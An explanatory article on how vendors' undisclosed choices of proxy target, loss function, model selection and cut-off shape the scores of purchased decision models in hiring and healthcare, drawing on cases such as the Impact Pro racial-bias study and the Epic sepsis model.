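# Hidden objectives in vendor-trained decision models

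## What happens when an organisation buys a decision model trained elsewhere?

A decision model is a computer program that turns recorded facts about a person into a score. Employers use these scores to choose whom to interview, hospitals use them to choose which patients need watching, and colleges use them to choose which students an adviser should call. Often the organisation using the score has bought or licensed the model from a company that trained it elsewhere. The model comes with a description of what the score is for, but this may leave out the outcome the model predicts, the errors its builders tried hardest to avoid, and the model's effects on different groups.

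The vendor is the company that builds, trains and usually tests the model. The deployer, or buyer, is the organisation that uses the model's scores in its decisions. The people the model scores may be applicants, patients, tenants or students, and they normally have no part in the purchase.

Organisations commonly buy decision models trained elsewhere. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the US used predictive models within their electronic records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% used models from their records software supplier, 52% used models from another outside developer and 50% used some of their own. Figures for hiring are less specific, because they cover many uses of AI besides scoring applicants. In surveys by the Society for Human Resource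 Management, cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 26% of US organisations used AI for personnel tasks in 2024 and 43% did in 2025.

Many public bodies lack the data, staff or capacity to train a model themselves, as Liu, Raji and colleagues point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which gives them a reason to buy one. Other people have then already made many of the choices about the model. The law professor Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that an organisation that starts using AI rarely itself makes all the relevant decisions about the system.

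### From purpose to decision

In an invented example, a hotel group needs front-desk staff and licenses a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor promises in its brochure that the tool will find the applicants who will do best in the job. This is the tool's stated purpose, which everyone can see. A model's stated purpose is what the vendor or deployer says it is for.

A manager may only want "good workers", as *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) puts it, but the people who build the model have to name an outcome for it to predict. No database records who does best in the job, so the vendor chooses an outcome that its earlier clients happened to record, such as whether a new employee was still in the post after twelve months. This outcome is the target, and its value for one person (stayed or left) is that person's label. The target is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used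 in place of one that nobody can measure directly. Because it stands in for the stated purpose, it is called a proxy target. The hotel group learns of this choice only if the vendor mentions it. Applicants are in a worse position. They lack access to scoring methods and filtering criteria, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026).

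Next the vendor gathers training data, such as the application forms of 20,000 people whom its earlier clients hired, each with a label. The facts on the forms that the model may use are its features. Some features carry information about a protected characteristic, an attribute such as sex, race or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. A postcode can be a strong clue to ethnicity, which makes it a proxy feature. The records also leave out everyone the earlier clients turned down, so nobody knows how those people would have done. The vendor can see all this, but the hotel group may be given only a line or two about it.

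Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. What counts as close depends on the loss function, the formula that says how heavily each kind of error counts. A common one for yes-or-no targets is log loss:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that the person stays, and y is 1 for someone who stayed and 0 for someone who left. An employee who stayed although the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds −ln 0.1, about 2.3, to the total. An employee who left although the model gave 0.9 adds the same amount, so log loss penalises the two mistakes equally. The vendor's engineers could instead multiply the penalty for one of them by five, which would shift the scores, and few people outside the vendor would know.

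Vendors usually train many versions of a model and keep one. Suppose version A predicts correctly for 780 of 1,000 people whose records the vendor held back for testing, and version B for 770. A vendor that chooses by accuracy keeps A. But suppose A would pass 50% of the men and 30% of the women, while B would pass 42% and 38%. Version A has a disparate impact, which is a markedly worse result for a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's. The ratio is 30/50, or 0.60, for A, which is well below the 0.80 threshold, and 38/42, or about 0.90, for B. A low ratio does not settle the legal question. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) explains that an employer can still defend the procedure as valid and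 necessary for the business, and a challenger can reply that a less harmful alternative existed. Version B might have been that alternative, but the hotel group never learns that it existed.

The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The score is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 people who score 0.7 stay for a year, and predicted and observed rates also agree at other score levels. Calibration concerns only the target, which here is staying for a year, so a perfectly calibrated score can still be a poor guide to who is good with guests.

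A score becomes a decision through a cut-off. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the rule is to act when R(x) > t, where R(x) is the predicted risk or probability for a person with features x and t is the cut-off. The cut-off may be based on capacity (the group can hold forty interviews) or on the cost of errors. If a wasted interview costs c and overlooking someone who would have stayed costs m, an interview is worthwhile when p × m > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(c + m), where p is the probability that the applicant would stay. A cut-off of 0.5 amounts to treating the two errors as equally costly. The hotel group keeps the vendor's suggested 0.7, which amounts to treating a wasted interview as more than twice as costly as an overlooked applicant. Perhaps nobody there would defend that ratio if asked, but to change it they would first have to notice that the cut-off is a choice.

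The tool comes with a certificate, which here means any statement by the vendor, or by an auditor it engages, that the model has passed a test of accuracy, fairness or compliance. This certificate gives an accuracy of 78%, meaning that the model predicted the target correctly for 78% of the vendor's test records. The figure may not hold for this hotel group, because vendors usually develop models on a different population from the one the buyer serves. Liu and colleagues conclude that many practitioners cannot rely on vendors' performance reports for this reason.

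The hotel group gets black-box access to the model, meaning it can submit cases and see scores but can't see the parameters, the code or the training data. Sharma and Molamohammadi write that employers often receive high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation, and that the vendor has little view of how its tool performs at each client. The recruiter sees a ranked list, and applicants find out whether they have been invited or rejected.

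### What "optimises for" can mean

Suppose a manager at the hotel group asks four people what the tool optimises for. They could all answer honestly and still give different answers. The salesperson says it finds the best front-desk staff, which is the stated purpose. An engineer at the vendor says it predicts who stays twelve months, which is the target. The colleague who compared the versions says it optimises for accuracy on a thousand test records. The recruiter, who works with the cut-off every day, thinks it is there to avoid wasted interviews.

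An applicant who would do the job well may not stay long. Ines would be superb at the desk but would probably leave for something better within the year, so she scores 0.35. Tom would be adequate and would stay, so he scores 0.80 and gets the interview. Both predictions may be sound, but the tool has still failed to do what the vendor's brochure described.

"Objective" is best kept for what training and set-up push the decisions towards: the combination of the target, the loss function, the rule for choosing among models and the cut-off. An objective is hidden if the deployer or the people being scored have not been told about it or do not recognise it, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. The gap between target and purpose can also differ between groups. If one group of employees quits early because the last bus leaves before the late shift ends, staying for a year measures their ability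 less well than other people's. This kind of difference is called label choice bias, and the standard example is hospital tools that predict medical costs instead of medical need.

Real products show the same gap between the stated aim and what the model predicts. DataRobot sells software that builds models automatically. Its customer guide, *Score Incoming Job Applicants*, opens with the aim of identifying "the most-qualified candidates", but the typical target DataRobot recommends is whether an applicant passes a recruiter's screen. (In the guide's sample list of features, the same column records the hiring manager's screen, which is a different event.) A model with that target predicts what recruiters did, whether their judgment was good or bad. DataRobot warns that models can reproduce past bias, and advises customers to remove qualified applicants who failed the screen from the training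 data.

Some vendors of finished products state plainly what their models are trained to predict. HireVue (2025), which sells automated scoring of recorded interviews, states that its models learn to predict an expert evaluator's rating of the answer. For its game-based tests, HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes two aims, to measure each competency accurately and to keep score differences between demographic groups small. A buyer can dispute a target that is stated this plainly. Eightfold describes its match score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, as "the degree of match between a candidate and a job position". Employers do not record a degree of match, so a buyer who had only that phrase would still have to ask which recorded event was used to represent one.

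### Ready-made products and automatic platforms

How much control a buyer has over training depends on what it buys. With a ready-made product, the vendor trains the model before the sale or without the customer's involvement. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes buyers of such fully managed services as delegating virtually all control to the provider. With an automatic model-building platform, the buyer supplies its own records and the software builds a model from them.

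In DataRobot's *Basic model workflow*, the customer uploads a table and types the name of the column to predict. The software picks a default measure for ranking models, then trains and compares them in rounds. In its full automatic mode, it trains a first set of models on 16% of the data, reruns the best sixteen on 32%, and then the best eight of those on 64%. The default measure for a yes-or-no target is log loss. DataRobot's *Optimization metrics* calls changing it "advanced functionality" and recommends it only for people who understand the alternatives. The cut-off for turning a probability into a yes or no starts at 0.5. Customers can change it beforehand, but according to DataRobot's *Select data and display threshold*, they cannot change it within a deployment once the model is live. They still receive the probability, so they could apply a different cut-off themselves.

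| Choice | Ready-made product | Automatic platform |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Vendor chooses; buyer may learn of it from documents | Buyer names a column in its own data |
| Training data | Vendor gathers and holds it | Buyer supplies it |
| Loss function and ranking measure | Vendor chooses, usually out of sight | Software sets a default; buyer can often change the ranking measure |
| Final model | Vendor chooses; buyer sees only the winner | Software ranks the versions; some platforms show them all |
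| Cut-off | Buyer can often set it, starting from the vendor's suggestion | Buyer sets it, starting from a default |

A platform buyer thus knows the target, because it specified it, but may know little about how the platform produced the model. Lewicki and colleagues found that platforms typically pick the "optimal" model on predictive performance alone, and that Google's platform at the time gave users only that model. DataRobot calls its own models "fully transparent and controlled by the organization". But in *Fairness Theatre*, by McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), data scientists at an Ontario college that built its student early-warning system on a platform of this type said they had limited sight of the automated steps and could not adjust the algorithms the software selected.

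In many products, the vendor and the buyer both shape the objective. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments in April 2019 and found that eight built models from the client's own employee data. These vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as sales figures or performance reviews. HireVue lets customers give some competencies more weight than others. It is often fair to say that the vendor chose the objective, but a buyer should check first.

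### Unnoticed, unmentioned or concealed

An objective can stay hidden because nobody noticed it. The vendor's engineers may have used a data column as the training target because it was available, without examining the choice further. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, describes how much discretion goes into turning a business goal into a target, and how often people who later evaluate a project take that step for granted. Even a buyer that chose the target itself can miss what it implies.

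In other cases the vendor knows the target but does not mention it, perhaps because no customer asked or because marketing staff wrote the product description. Some of the vendors in the survey by Raghavan and colleagues did not specify what their assessments predicted. This evidence is limited, since a vendor may explain in a sales meeting what it leaves off its website.

An objective is concealed when someone knows about it, expects the buyer or the public to object, and takes steps to hide it from them. In most documented cases, though, either nobody noticed the objective or the vendor did not mention it. McConvey and colleagues similarly use the terms of procurement, rather than intentional deception, to explain fairness figures that look good while students fare no better. Concealment may be more common than these cases suggest, because it leaves few documents behind when it succeeds.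 Still, a buyer who looks only for bad faith will miss most hidden objectives.

A model may also learn something other than what its training rewarded. Training rewards correct predictions on the training records, and quite different rules can predict those records equally well. Suppose most of the long-staying employees in the vendor's data came from one client whose application form had an extra page. A model could do well in training by responding to the length of the form, then predict poorly at the hotel group, where every form is the same length. Raghavan and colleagues warn that correlations with no theoretical justification may not last or carry over to new settings. Even if the vendor fully disclosed its target, loss function and cut-off, the disclosure would not mention the extra page, because nobody chose to use it.

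## How can a model be trained to predict something other than its stated purpose?

A model's developers often move from its stated purpose to a recorded outcome in several small steps, each of which looks reasonable at the time.

### From a vague aim to a column of data

Samir Passi and Solon Barocas describe one such case in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked in the data science team involved. CarCorp (a pseudonym) collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager there wanted data scientists to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

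The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers have different approval processes, so the first target was each dealer's decision about each person.

CarCorp handled close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had financed, and its data scientists reported that they had too little data to predict dealers' decisions. The company then turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in those decisions. It could not legally obtain exact scores without people's consent. It had only approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads, and the ranges from different suppliers overlapped. The business analysts then recalled the market wisdom that people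 with a score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. Most of the ranges fell on one side of that threshold, so the target changed from dealers' decisions to whether a person's credit score was above 500.

Nobody involved set out to mislead anyone. Passi and Barocas report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of its choices, and that the available data, the price of buying more and the needs of the business influenced them much more. But the change of target mattered to the people looking for loans. Under the first target, CarCorp would have sent each person's details to the dealer most likely to finance them. Under the second, it might never have passed on anyone with a score below 500, including people whom some dealer would have accepted. The first target, though, would have reproduced whatever prejudices the dealers already had. Passi and Barocas do not think it is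 obvious which target is fairer.

The model never went into use. Its accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project. If it had worked, dealers who paid for better leads would have received guesses about credit scores instead.

This is one project at one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found much the same improvisation when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The data scientists judged possible targets by five criteria: validity (whether the target measures what it should), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. If the first candidate was too hard to predict, they might swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one. They can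 therefore end up rejecting a target that matches the purpose well for one that is easier to predict. Guerdan and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to this approach. The data scientists often knew that their targets were imperfect, sometimes found inventive solutions, and sometimes gave up a project when no target would do. A buyer who sees only the finished product doesn't learn which targets the team rejected.

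In other cases the deployer knows what the model really predicts, but the people it scores do not. Passi and Barocas give the example of "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how strongly each applicant will respond to a discount. Applicants would still know this discount as financial aid. A $20,000 scholarship could cover a year's tuition for one needy student, or the university could split it into four $5,000 discounts to attract four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four would each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, which would bring the university an extra $240,000 over four years.

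### Perfect on the target, wrong about the purpose

A little algebra shows why good test results do not protect a buyer from a badly chosen target. Write Y* for the quantity the buyer wants to know, such as a patient's need for care, and Y for the target, such as the patient's medical costs next year. The model's score, R, is its prediction of Y. Suppose that each unit of need leads to $1,000 of care in group A but only $800 in group B, perhaps because people in group B live further from a clinic:

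Group A: Y = 1,000 × Y*

Group B: Y = 800 × Y*

Suppose the vendor's model predicts costs perfectly, so that R = Y for every patient. The vendor finds no errors when testing it on either group, and a score of 4,000 means costs of $4,000 for any patient. But recovering a patient's need from the score requires dividing by the rate for that patient's group. Need is R/1,000 in group A and R/800 in group B.

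A hospital that admits patients to a programme at a score of 4,000 therefore admits those in group A at a need of 4, but those in group B only at a need of 5. It admits a patient in group A with a need of 4.1, who will cost $4,100, but not a patient in group B with a need of 4.5, who will cost $3,600.

The same point holds for imperfect models. Let E[Y | R, A] stand for the average of Y among people in group A with score R. The score treats the two groups alike on the target if

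E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]

and alike on the purpose if

E[Y* | R, A] = E[Y* | R, B].

The second equation can fail even when the first holds at every score. When it fails because the target measures the purpose differently in the two groups, the result is label choice bias. If the rate were $800 in both groups, cost would still be a proxy, but nobody would lose a place because of their group.

More accurate cost predictions can make this worse. Suppose a model uses only each patient's need, and the two groups are equally large at every level of need. For a need of 4, it would predict $3,600, halfway between the two groups' costs of $4,000 and $3,200. It would be wrong about every patient's costs, but equally needy patients would get equal scores. If the vendor adds last year's bills to the features, the model can learn which patients tend to receive less care. Its cost predictions then improve,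 but patients in group B move down the ranking.

Testing on fresh records does not help if those records contain the same kind of label. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test data share a flaw, no one can tell from the data when the model is making mistakes. The buyer needs a separate measure of Y*.

### The hospital study

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from dedicated nurses and more appointments with their doctors, but they are expensive and places are scarce. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the US each year. The paper does not name the product, but press reports identified it as Impact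 Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum.

Unlike most outsiders, the researchers had the tool's scores, its inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

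The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The score predicted cost well, and patients with similar scores had nearly the same costs whether they were Black or White. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

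Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. The gap is therefore hard to explain by how doctors record diagnoses.

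Spending linked the two findings. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for some kinds of care, such as inpatient surgery and specialist visits, and higher costs for others, such as emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why spending differed, but they list plausible reasons. Insured people may still lack transport, childcare or time off work, and some Black patients have good reason to distrust the health system. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

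Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how this affected places in the programme. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic referrals rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is a good measure of the disparity but a poor forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation sorted patients by their actual health that year, which can't be known in advance.

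For a more realistic comparison, the researchers also trained three models of their own. They used the same method and data for each, again without race, and changed only the target. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

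| Target | Share of all costs found in this group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the models differ little in accuracy compared with the Black share of the top group, which nearly doubles between them. That seems broadly right, although a buyer who cared only about costs would find about a quarter less in costs with the chronic-conditions model. Each model was the best of the three at predicting its own target. A vendor that compares them by how well they predict total costs will therefore choose the one with the fewest Black patients in the top group, without looking at race.

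### Was cost a reasonable target?

There is a decent case for predicting patients' costs instead of their health. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may benefit most from extra care. Sicker people generally cost more, and insurers already record every patient's costs carefully, while health has many dimensions and no single accepted measure. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable on these grounds, and add that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies did the same.

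Evidence suggests that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on other things, such as primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable costs would therefore match the aim of preventing crises better than predicting total costs.

The hospital wants to find the patients who would gain most from the programme, which requires estimating how each of them would do with it and without it. Health systems avoid that harder problem by assuming that the neediest patients gain the most, so even a perfect measure of need would be a proxy for benefit. Vendors then use cost as a proxy for need. A buyer could accept the first proxy and still object to the second.

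### What the hospitals could have known

Impact Pro's prediction target was already public three years before the hospital study. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) compared 42 models from ten suppliers for the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks. Its summary of Impact Pro states that the model predicts future expenditures and the probability of a hospital stay. The summary, which draws on the vendor's material, also describes the outputs as useful for designing care management, so a reader could easily have concluded that the score suited that purpose.

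The comparison would not have revealed the gap. Hileman and Steele ran the models on a sample of a million insured people and judged the models by how well they predicted spending. One of their measures was the predictive ratio, a group's average predicted cost divided by its average actual cost, with both scaled to the whole population. A ratio of 100% means the model is unbiased for that group on average. They calculated it by medical condition, age and sex, cost range, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. A breakdown by race would probably have shown no problem anyway. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly equal costs, and a tool with that property gets a ratio close to 100% for both groups.

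This objective was hidden only in the sense that people did not recognise it. The hospitals held the scores and medical records needed to discover it, and the researchers completed their analysis before they had any contact with the manufacturer. But someone first had to suspect that a high "risk" score meant a risk of high bills, and then think to compare the scores with health instead of cost.

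### The vendor's reply

UnitedHealth Group responded that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Brian Powers, one of the study's authors, also said that the algorithm had done a great job of predicting costs, and that the problem lay with organisations that used cost as a proxy for need, in remarks reprinted by Medicare Agent News (2019).

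Obermeyer and colleagues write that the stated goal of the tool they studied is to predict complex health needs, so that hospitals can direct help to the right patients. It is fair to describe the model as a predictor of cost, but a vendor that offers a cost score for choosing patients has at least helped to create the confusion between cost and need.

Optum also called the study's conclusion "misleading", in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database. It argued that hospitals should use the cost model as one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The hospital data allow a partial check of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, at each band's actual enrolment rate, the share would have been 18.3%. The researchers' test could not distinguish this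 difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors' expertise therefore did very little to offset the effect of choosing cost as the target at this hospital, though the doctors may have had good reasons that the data do not capture, and eligibility rules also affected who joined.

### What has changed since

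After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the patients, features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

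The new label still included cost, and about 16% of the excess remained after the repair. Other accounts make the repair sound more complete. For example, the journal's summary, printed with the paper, describes a reformulated algorithm that no longer uses costs as a proxy for need and "eliminates" the bias.

The 84% figure is also an experimental result. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development, and that they were working with the company unpaid. The Star Tribune reported that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. They called on the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Impact Pro was still in use in early 2023, when researchers at Princeton and Microsoft chose it as a case study. A hospital that wants to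 know which label its current version uses should ask Optum for a written answer.

Recent research suggests that general practice has changed less than one might expect from the study's fame. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers still judge most automated decision systems by predictive accuracy, and that nothing holds those systems accountable for producing good outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two software tools made to help data scientists construct a target. Most available tools, including those for checking fairness, are used after the target has been chosen.

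### How general is the problem?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), a group from Princeton and Microsoft, regard Impact Pro as one example of a widespread fault. Their paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight especially consequential ones. Of their seven objections, the most relevant here is "target-construct mismatch", where the construct is what the developer really wants to predict.

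Wang and colleagues argue that developers can rarely observe the construct directly, so the target will nearly always differ from it to some degree. Accuracy on the target therefore does not establish accuracy on the construct. If the difference is related to race or another characteristic, the developer's claims of fairness fail too. Social scientists often use imperfect proxies, but usually to study whole populations. Wang and colleagues think the errors matter far more when an institution uses the proxy to make decisions about individuals.

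COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants before trial, is meant to estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Its target for the risk of crime is re-arrest, but not every crime leads to an arrest, and arrests also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to help officials in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It predicts whether somebody will report the child again within two years and whether the authorities will place the child in care. When the tool came into use, its creators compared its accuracy to a mammogram's, citing a figure of 77%. That figure was for predicting placement, which is a decision by the authorities and may not reflect what happened to the child.

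Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of mismatch for these two tools and for Impact Pro. For the other five systems, including HireVue's, their evidence was partial or came from closely related products. They conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and deployers should have to justify it before using it. In the abstract of the published 2024 version, they reword the thesis, writing that such systems "fail on their own terms" because of these concerns.

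The weak point in the argument is the step from showing that a model's training target differs from its stated purpose to concluding that the difference is serious. Every measurement is imperfect, and an imperfect target does harm only if it leads to worse decisions than the available alternatives.

The alternatives to predictive models also have hidden or muddled objectives. Wang and colleagues discuss Johnson and Zhang's work on the categories that public agencies use to set priorities. Officials rarely spell out the goals behind these categories or test whether they achieve them, and a well-organised interest group can get its own members added to the list. A model at least has a definite target that somebody could inspect. Wang and colleagues accept much of this criticism but point out that simple categories are easier for the public to argue about. When American officials put health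 workers near the front of the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, anyone could see the rule and dispute the reasons for it. A model whose target is unknown to the buyer offers neither a target to inspect nor a simple rule for the public to debate.

Another reply is that some decisions need only a good prediction. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compare them to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends only on the chance of rain. Their main example is avoiding hip and knee replacements for patients who would die within a year of the operation and so gain little from it. Giving the riskiest tenth of these operations to other patients would avert 10,512 futile ones, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that survival is a poor measure of benefit, since a patient can survive with severe complications, and patients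 differ in how much they value the operation. The umbrella argument works when the model predicts the same outcome the decision is meant to achieve, and this example suggests that this is seldom the case in medicine.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when pursuing a proxy does harm. In one of Neth's examples, value is the sum of two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25. The resulting total of about 4.25 is worse for someone who started with 3 of each good, a total of 6, but better for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Neth uses the example to show that pursuing a proxy does not always do harm. By analogy, a cost score might improve on a hospital's previous way of filling its programme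 if that was bad enough, even though a better target would do more good.

There is also evidence that prediction can contribute to useful programmes. Liu and colleagues, four of whom wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. They also cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which suggested weak effects or none. They argue that researchers should judge a system by what happens to people after it changes decisions, with accuracy as only one part of the evaluation. This standard puts less emphasis on whether the target exactly matches the construct, and it would have been a better test of Impact Pro than the accuracy of its cost predictions.

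*Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* argues for predicting counterfactual outcomes, which here means how a person would fare under each possible decision. It presents such predictions as reasons that officials could use in public argument. For a care programme, these predictions would come closer to answering the original question of who would benefit. But they require stronger assumptions or more data, and the developer still has to decide which recorded outcome counts as faring well. If the developer chose lower bills, the programme could still send nurses to the wrong people, even if the model accurately predicted how much each patient's bills would fall.

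## Which other training choices set goals the buyer never sees?

Even with a well-chosen target, a vendor has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another, which candidate model to keep, and whose records to train on. A buyer may know the target without seeing these decisions or the vendor's interest in selling the product.

### The price of each error

Suppose a hospital model gives each patient a probability p of developing an infection, and a nurse examines every patient the model flags. Write c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and c_FN for the cost of a miss (a "false negative"). The reasoning is the same as for the hotel group's interviews: flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p) × c_FP, is no more than the expected cost of a miss, p × c_FN. The hospital should therefore flag the patient when

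p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is again 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A patient with a 20% chance of infection sees the nurse at a cut-off of 0.1 but not at 0.5. A default of 0.5 therefore amounts to a judgement that a missed infection is no worse than a wasted visit, even if the engineer who left it there never considered either.

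The formula works only if p is a real probability, and many commercial scores are not. For those scores, a hospital can work backwards from results. If one flagged patient in ten has the infection, there are nine false alarms for each true one, so examining every flagged patient is worthwhile only if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. In general, a miss must be worse than a false alarm by a factor of at least the number of false alarms per true alarm.

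Vendors can also build the costs into the score itself. If training multiplies the log-loss penalty by w for every patient who did develop the infection, a well-fitted model gives a patient with true probability p a score of

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 9 and p = 0.1, the score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.5. The hospital sees a neutral-looking cut-off of 0.5, but the model flags patients once their risk reaches 10%. That may well be the right policy, but the hospital would discover the 10% threshold only by checking how many patients with a score of 0.5 become infected.

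### How the vendor ranks its candidates

A vendor that ranks candidate models by accuracy also treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop the infection. Model A flags nobody, so it makes 50 errors and is 95% accurate. Model B finds 40 of the 50 but raises 100 false alarms, so it makes 110 errors and is 89% accurate. Ranking by accuracy selects A, which is useless. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, A's errors do as much harm as 450 false alarms, and B's do as much as 190.

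For rare conditions, developers therefore often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUROC doesn't reward a model for flagging nobody, but it also doesn't account for how harmful the errors are or how rare the condition is, so a model with a high AUROC can still overwhelm staff with false alarms.

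When a platform ranks candidate models automatically, customers may be unable to correct the ranking. McConvey and colleagues report that the Ontario college's data scientists could try to improve their model only by adding new columns of data. Noticing a bad ranking would therefore not have helped them much. It is hard to say how often this kind of ranking discards a better or fairer model, because buyers rarely see the rejected candidates.

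### Other customers' records

Vendors often pool records from several customers to get enough training data, but a later buyer may serve a different population. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) give the hypothetical example of a bank that enters a new market and finds that its credit score performs poorly for customers over 60.

Pooling can also build other organisations' decisions into the model, if the label records something their staff did. If doctors at one hospital order antibiotics at the first sign of fever and doctors at another wait for a laboratory result, the two hospitals will produce different labels for identical patients. The buyer gets a model that blends both practices.

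### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example that combines several of these choices is a model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Quick treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

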